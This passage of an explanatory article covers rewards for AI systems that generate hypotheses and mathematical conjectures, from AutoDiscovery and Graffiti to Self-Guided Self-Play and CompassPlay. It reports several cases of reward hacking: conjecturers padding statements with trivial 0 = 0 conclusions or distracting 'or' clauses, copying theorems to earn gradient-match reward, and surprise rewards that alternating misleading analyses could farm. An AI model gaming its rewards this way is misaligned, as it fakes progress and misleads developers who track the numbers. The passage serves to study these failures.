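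The earlier votes are counted again because GPT-4o's later votes tend not to reflect them. In one test, its belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan fell from 0.96 to 0.51 after it saw 25 statements in favour and 25 against. Such balanced evidence should have changed its belief less. Combining both sets of votes gave 0.74.

The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one builds on the chain of experiments above it. To choose a branch, the system calculates

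score = S/N + C√(2 ln M / N)

where S is the number of surprises found in the branch, N is the number of times the search has visited it, M is the number of visits to its parent, and C is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches that the system has rarely explored.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods using the same reward, and did best on 17 datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini, a simpler search that always follows the most successful branch did equally well. These results measure how efficiently the system finds surprises, but not whether the surprises are worth finding.

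### When a belief moves and moves back

In a February 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the absolute change in average belief. A result that moves the average belief close to 0.5 but not across it now earns some reward, which gives the search more feedback. But absolute changes lack the property that protects IGPO, as the following paths show. The signed gain is the change in the probability of the right verdict.

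| Belief in a hypothesis | Signed gain | Sum of absolute changes | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis: 0.5, then 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.53 bits |
| True hypothesis: 0.5, 0.9, then 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 bits |
| False hypothesis: 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 bits |

In the second row, one analysis changes the model's belief by 0.4 and another reverses the change. The signed reward is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, since the model has gained nothing. The sum of absolute changes is 0.8, twice the reward for reaching the right conclusion and staying there. A system trained on the sum of absolute changes could earn reward indefinitely by alternating between misleading analyses and corrections.

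Computing the signed gain requires the right verdict, which a discovery system doesn't have. Rewarding a fall in uncertainty would avoid the problem in the second row without needing that verdict. But as the third row shows, a model that overturns a confident, false belief earns nothing if it ends up equally confident of the opposite, even though scientists value this kind of discovery most.

AutoDiscovery measures belief in each hypothesis only once before and once after its analysis, so it can't collect the 0.8 in exactly this way. But it can come close by testing variations of the same idea. It asks GPT-4o for each initial belief without showing it the results of earlier experiments, so GPT-4o can be surprised by the same pattern in men, then in women, then in people over 50. This resembles the noisy television, except that the pattern here is learnable and GPT-4o doesn't learn it.

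The software groups duplicates and counts each group once, but only after the search has used up its budget. Annotators agreed that 91% of the pairs it grouped were duplicates. They looked only at pairs from the same group, so this figure doesn't measure how many duplicates the software missed.

### Does a surprised model mean a surprised expert?

A language model can be surprised by something every specialist knows. To test this objection, Agarwal and colleagues collected 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets and had three people with a master's degree or doctorate rate each one. The hypotheses came from searches with four different rewards. One was Bayesian surprise, and the other three were the model's own judgments of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

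| Reward guiding the search | Surprising to raters | Interesting (0 to 1) | Useful (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change of belief clearly worked better than asking the model for its opinion. But the hypotheses found through Bayesian surprise were no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The results could also mean that surprise is a poor guide to what is worth knowing.

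The raters were also less expert than the paper's term "domain experts" suggests. They were recruits from an online platform whose degrees could be in any of several technical fields, from engineering to natural sciences, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Raters who described themselves as highly familiar with a dataset were surprised 62% of the time, and those with low familiarity 64%. If familiarity on this scale reflected real expertise, we might expect a larger difference. (The medium group's figure was 66%, so the overall 67% can't be a simple average of the three groups.)

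The survey asked people how strongly they believed each hypothesis and whether it was interesting or useful, but not whether the result had surprised them. The researchers presumably counted a rater as surprised when this belief conflicted with the system's result. That measures whether the result contradicts common expectations, not whether a specialist would find it new. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprising a model is only a proxy for novelty to humans and suggest taking the scientific literature into account.

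### Faulty analyses surprise too

A result can also contradict expectations because it is wrong. If a coding error reversed the relationship between health and lifespan, GPT-4o's stated belief would probably change, and the result would contradict the raters' beliefs too. The 67% figure therefore doesn't show whether the results were discoveries or mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues checked for mistakes separately. Two annotators examined 175 hypotheses from one dataset and judged about 98% of the experiments valid and about 98% of the implementations faithful to the plan. This is reassuring, but the sample covered the search as a whole, while users will mostly look at the surprises. If 2% of all analyses were faulty, and 80% of faulty analyses but only 20% of sound ones produced a surprise, faulty analyses would make up about 7.5% of the surprises. A search that returns to branches with many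 surprises could raise this share further if the same error affects related analyses.

A correctly implemented analysis can still mislead. In most fields, surprises were more often shifts from belief to disbelief than the reverse, which can happen when a small dataset fails to show a real effect. One of the paper's sample outputs uses data on 80 people to test whether education changes the link between Alzheimer's stage and cognitive test scores. The software warns that the variables may be too closely related to separate. The analysis finds no effect, but it had little chance of detecting a moderate one. A model that had expected an effect might still shift to disbelief and earn the reward.

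Chance produces errors in the other direction. If a system tests 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 will appear to be true, and the least plausible of these will be the most surprising. Repeating each surprising analysis on data held back from the search would remove most of these chance findings, but coding errors would produce the same wrong result again.

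## Mathematics: rewarding conjectures that are worth proving

A proof checker rejects faulty proofs, whereas a faulty data analysis can earn a reward for surprise. A formal proof is written in a precise artificial language, and every step follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

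A Lean proof establishes that a statement is true, but Lean accepts proofs of trivial statements such as "0 = 0" and "17 × 19 = 323" as readily as a proof of a deep theorem. Surprisal doesn't distinguish them either, because every theorem carries 0 bits for an ideal reader. Developers who want a system to choose its own statements therefore have to reward something else, such as how difficult a statement is or how much it helps with another problem.

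### Graffiti: keeping only what adds something

Siemion Fajtlowicz faced this problem with Graffiti, one of the first programs to produce mathematical conjectures. Graffiti proposed inequalities about the properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024) explains that systematically combining formulas produces an enormous number of inequalities that hold for every graph in a database but are of no use to mathematicians.

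Fajtlowicz's remedy, the Dalmatian heuristic, has two tests, which *The Optimist* (2024) describes. A conjecture must hold for every graph in the database, and for at least one of them it must give a stronger limit than all earlier conjectures. Suppose the program is looking for lower limits on some property of three graphs:

| | Graph 1 | Graph 2 | Graph 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 4 | 6 | 9 | |
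| Earlier conjecture: at least | 3 | 3 | 5 | Already accepted |
| Conjecture A: at least | 2 | 3 | 4 | Rejected: never stronger |
| Conjecture B: at least | 2 | 5 | 4 | Accepted: stronger for graph 2 |
| Conjecture C: at least | 5 | 5 | 5 | Rejected: false for graph 1 |

This resembles Carnap and Bar-Hillel's rule that a sentence's information is what it adds to existing knowledge. Graffiti judges what a conjecture adds by examples instead of by logic, so it doesn't have to work out which statements follow from others. It also sets aside older conjectures that a new one makes redundant, in case someone later refutes the new one. That can happen because Graffiti tests conjectures only on the graphs in its database.

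*The Optimist* credits Graffiti with many conjectures that contributed to graph theory and mathematical chemistry. But Graffiti did not learn, so it could not get better at exploiting the rule. A model trained to pass the same tests could write a cumbersome formula that happens to give a strong bound for one unusual graph.

### Minimo and the return of 0 = 0

Newer systems learn through self-play, in which a conjecturer proposes problems and a solver tries to solve them. A proof checker marks the attempts, so the method needs no human-written answers. The conjecturer's reward determines what the system practises.

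*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a subject. One small language model, initially untrained, both proposes conjectures and tries to prove them, and software restricts it to symbols that keep each statement well formed. In each of five rounds, the model writes 200 conjectures and searches for proofs. The software then labels the proved statements by the probability the model assigned to their proofs. The least probable 10% count as hard, the most probable half as trivial, and the rest as easy. The model trains on these labels so that it can produce hard statements on request.

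At first the model could prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, which gave it little to learn from, so Poesia and colleagues also used the failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, which becomes an extra training example. The software keeps only new statements, because searches constantly prove facts such as 0 = 0 again.

Without these extra examples, the conjectures that Minimo could prove became easy in all three subjects tested (propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory). In arithmetic, they were mostly trivial truths that added new combinations of assumptions that the proof didn't need, often to the conclusion 0 = 0. The share of arithmetic conjectures that Minimo proved rose sharply, which would have looked like progress to a developer who tracked only that number.

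The full method kept the conjectures difficult. In group theory, the longest proof grew from 4 steps to 9 over the five rounds. But the statement that needed nine steps was this:

For every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Here e is the element that, like the number 1, changes nothing when you multiply by it. Removing the multiplications by e turns the conclusion into e = (g⁻¹)², which is the assumption. The statement is harder to prove than 0 = 0, but no more informative. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo can't add definitions or reuse theorems it has proved, so it usually makes a conjecture harder by making it longer.

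Practising on such statements still helped the solver. Later versions of the model proved more theorems from a classic logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean, though neither was in the training data. A conjecture can therefore be a useful exercise even if it is worthless to a reader, so the two purposes may need different rewards.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

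Dong and Ma (2025) applied self-play to large language models with STP (Self-play Theorem Prover). Its conjecturer aims for "barely provable" statements, which the current solver can only just prove. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026), STP also filters out inelegant conjectures, because the conjecturer tends to produce artificially complicated ones. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures also tend to concentrate on a few topics, even when the starting statements are varied.

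Dong and Ma later joined Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, who ran self-play for much longer and found that conjecturers learn to exploit a reward for difficulty. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the guide. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

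1. For every target problem that the solver has never solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new problem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide scores each new problem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time. The conjecturer trains on the reward below.

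reward = guide score × (1 − solve rate)

Suppose the conjecturer writes an ugly problem and a clean one:

| Problem | Guide score | Measured solve rate | Difficulty alone | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugly | 0.1 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Clean | 0.8 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A reward for difficulty alone gives the ugly problem a higher score, but under the full reward the clean problem scores more than four times as high as the ugly one. The full reward is multiplied by the guide score, so a guide score of zero reduces the whole reward to zero. This gives the guide more influence than the small relevance bonus has in Meta's reward for long answers.

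A problem gets no reward if all eight attempts to solve it fail. The problem may be false or too hard, or the attempts may have been unlucky, and Lean can't show which. Without this rule, the difficulty term would give its highest reward to impossible problems. The easiest 30% of problems in each batch also get no reward.

The rule for unsolved problems also penalises some good ones. If the solver can prove a problem in 5% of attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts fail and the problem receives zero reward. With these zeros included, and leaving aside the 30% rule, the difficulty term is highest on average for problems that the solver can prove about a quarter of the time, so it favours moderately hard problems over barely provable ones.

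The guide gives up to 8 points: up to 5 for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion, and 1 for having no needless assumptions. If the conclusion is very complex, such as a list of unrelated alternatives, the total is zero. "0 = 0" would probably get 3 points for neatness alone, but it earns nothing because the solver proves it every time, making the difficulty term 1 − 1 = 0. A copy of the target with its variables renamed would also get 3 points, but it will usually earn nothing because the solver hasn't been able to solve the target.

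Bailey and colleagues developed this rubric by reading generated problems during a long trial run, looking for flaws, and instructing the guide to mark them down. The guide therefore catches the kinds of exploitation they had already noticed. It also stays fixed during training. They expect a fixed guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems, because what counts as a helpful stepping stone changes as the solver improves.

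### What the guide contributed

The targets were 3,323 problems, from below high-school level to undergraduate mathematics, that software had translated into Lean. Lean can check a proof of the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the original problem. Some translations were impossible to prove, so Bailey and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to remove problems with suspected errors from an initial set of 5,000.

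They compared SGS with three ordinary reinforcement learning methods that trained only on the targets. For each method, they measured the share of targets that the solver had solved at least once and fitted a curve to estimate where this share would level off. The estimate for SGS was 7% higher than for the best of the three. SGS also overtook STP after about a million generated proofs.

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Without the guide, more than 80% of the conjecturer's problems eventually had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is, so a conjecturer can hide a provable part among distractions, which is the mathematical equivalent of giving a vague answer. Without the guide, the solver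 had more solvable problems to practise on but solved fewer targets.

The difference was small, however. The estimated final share of solved targets was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, and repeated curve fits varied by about 1.1 points. The version without the guide still clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning, even though it generated convoluted problems.

Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. In another test without the guide, Bailey and colleagues simply asked the conjecturer for theorems that were interesting but not too difficult. It produced many suitably hard problems, but the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The solver did better with a conjecturer that saw the targets but wasn't trained. It still did worse than with either conjecturer that was trained with the targets, because it soon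 learned to solve most of the untrained conjecturer's problems.

The conjecturer also depends on a solver whose attempts vary. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its attempts became so similar that it solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and SGS did no better than CISPO alone.

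The 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost a hundred times as large. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem. The smaller one trained on these problems for 200 rounds with eight attempts at each per round, 1,600 in total, and one success counted as solving a target. The comparison shows how much a small model can improve with long practice on a fixed set of problems, but doesn't show that it is better at proving theorems in general.

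### CompassPlay: rewarding what the solver would learn

Two problems with the same solve rate earn the same reward for difficulty, even if the solver learns something useful from only one of them. *CompassPlay* (2026), a September preprint, describes a method that tries to reward problems for what the solver learns from them. Training on a problem shifts a network's weights in a direction called the gradient. The software computes this direction for a new problem and for a set of reference problems that represent what the developers want the solver to learn. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

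Like compression progress, this rewards learning instead of difficulty, but only learning that serves a chosen goal. It also takes fairly little compute, because the solver doesn't have to train on each problem to find out whether it helps.

The researchers first tried the method on programming problems, using 32 mathematics problems as the reference and keeping them hidden from the conjecturer. Over three runs, the solver averaged 58.4% on programming tests, compared with 56.9% when the conjecturer was rewarded for difficulty. On mathematics tests, the averages were 50.4% and 47.7%, but the new method's score varied between runs by about as much as this difference. A single run in which the conjecturer earned no reward scored 48.0% on mathematics, so rewarding difficulty had no visible benefit there.

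CompassPlay's Lean experiments used the same 3,323 targets as SGS but a different kind of reference. The conjecturer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference was the gradient of that proof. The easiest way to match this gradient is to repeat the theorem, and the conjecturer learned to do so. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures that qualified for a reward were near-copies. In a closer check at round 39, 77.5% were identical to the original apart from names and spacing. Copying usually earns no reward in SGS because its examples are unsolved, but CompassPlay's examples were solvable by design.

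To fix this, the researchers multiplied the reward by novelty, which is 1 minus the overlap between the two statements' symbols. A copy with a cosine of 1 and an overlap of 0.95 earns 0.05, while a different theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.28. After this change, fewer than 0.5% of conjectures were near-copies between rounds 60 and 150. However, comparing symbols can miss copies with renamed variables. At round 40, the usual measure flagged 1.5% of conjectures as near-copies, compared with 4.5% after the researchers standardised the names.

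The table compares three versions of the reward with a reward for difficulty alone. The last column is the average difference in solved targets between rounds 15 and 115.

| Reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Targets solved, relative to difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient match only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Both | 0% | +13.6 |

After 150 rounds, the combined reward had led to 2,031 solved targets and the difficulty reward to 2,010. The combined reward had reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, using 40% less computing time. But each Lean result comes from a single run, so a gap of 21 problems out of 3,323 could easily be due to chance. The same caution applies to the table, where a conjecturer that copied most of its examples did no worse than the difficulty reward. Rewarding novelty alone gave the worst result, which is consistent with the idea that being different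 does not make a problem worth solving.

### Measuring diversity and interest

CompassPlay's novelty factor compares each conjecture with only one other statement, so a conjecturer could still write many variations on a single idea, each different enough from the statement it is compared with. In June 2026, Chen and Li proposed a measure for the whole collection of conjectures.

They treat all theorems as points in a network. Two theorems are neighbours if every solver of a given type would have almost the same success rate on both. Theorems that need different skills are usually not neighbours, because some solver will be good at one and bad at the other.

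Chen and Li prove that, if this network is well connected, the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially over the rounds, even if the conjecturer moves to neighbouring theorems at random. But these theorems may all be increasingly complicated arithmetic exercises. Chen and Li therefore suggest also counting the theorems within a few steps of what the solver can already prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, but one solver's six are in a single cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second solver has more new theorems within reach.

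To apply this to training, they imagine starting from a randomly chosen training theorem and taking a few random steps through the network. If every theorem has equal weight, the diversity of the training set is proportional to

1 / Σ p(x)²

where p(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x. If the walk is equally likely to end at any of 4 theorems, the result is 4, and if there are 12 such theorems, it is 12. Variations on one idea add little because their walks tend to end in the same places.

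This measure would discourage repetition and the narrow range of topics seen in STP. But using it requires a way to find a theorem's neighbours, which the theory assumes is available. It also doesn't measure whether anyone wants the theorems, so a collection could score highly by covering many subjects that interest nobody.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn what makes mathematics interesting. Their system builds new definitions and conjectures from a few basic concepts, and a short program scores how interesting each one is. These scores guide what the system builds on next. A language model repeatedly rewrites the best of these programs, and each new program is rated by how many items from a list of known mathematics the system finds in 60 seconds when using it. For number theory, the list had 180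 concepts, conjectures and theorems based on an introductory textbook.

The table shows the average number of listed items the system found. EvoAbstract is the researchers' own search method, which saves useful pieces of code for reuse. FunSearch is an earlier method without this feature.

| Source of the interest score | Starting from zero and counting | Starting from arithmetic | Finite fields |
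|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten: novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten: fewest construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Average of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The learned scores did best, and when starting from arithmetic they found more than twice as many items as any handwritten score. A simple preference for concepts with short constructions also beat the average program that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt. Novelty did no better than chance in two of the three settings. (The printed formula gives a higher score to concepts that resemble more of the others, so this result may reveal little about novelty.)

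Even the best scores overrated the concept "equals", which is useful early on, and this led to many redundant or vacuous statements. The system also found few of the conjectures on the list, though it did rediscover concepts such as divisibility and prime numbers. Training rewards only items already on the list, so a new concept gets no direct reward, even if mathematicians would find it fascinating.

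### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

People can also avoid trivial theorems by choosing the problems themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant. Many answer questions that mathematicians had left open, so at least some people wanted the answers, but OpenAI was selecting from its own model's work.

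Mathematicians' early assessments concern individual papers and differ widely. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics, as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. The claimed result is that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis would lower the limit to 1/2. However, this paper is a poor guide to the rest of the collection. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that it was an exception to the fixed procedure behind most of the results, and that people edited the text for readability.

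Other experts were unimpressed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* cites researchers who found nonsensical explanations in some manuscripts and previously proved results in others. An independent advisory group of mathematicians agreed that the collection includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

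Some of the manuscripts also contained errors. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a mistaken sign and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 300 of the results had formal versions, so Lean could verify only part of the collection.

These reactions don't show what share of the results is significant. For a better estimate, specialists would need to rate a random sample, preferably mixed with human papers and with the source of each hidden. Neither OpenAI's choice of what to publish nor verification in Lean can replace these ratings.

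Even a correct answer to an important question may give mathematicians less than they want, because they also want to know why it is true. The ideas in a proof may help with other problems. If mathematicians considered a conjecture equally likely to be true or false, learning that it is true gives them 1 bit of information, whether or not they can follow the proof. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems with AI could undermine the purpose of mathematics. A reward that depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof gives an unintelligible proof the same credit as one that explains the result.
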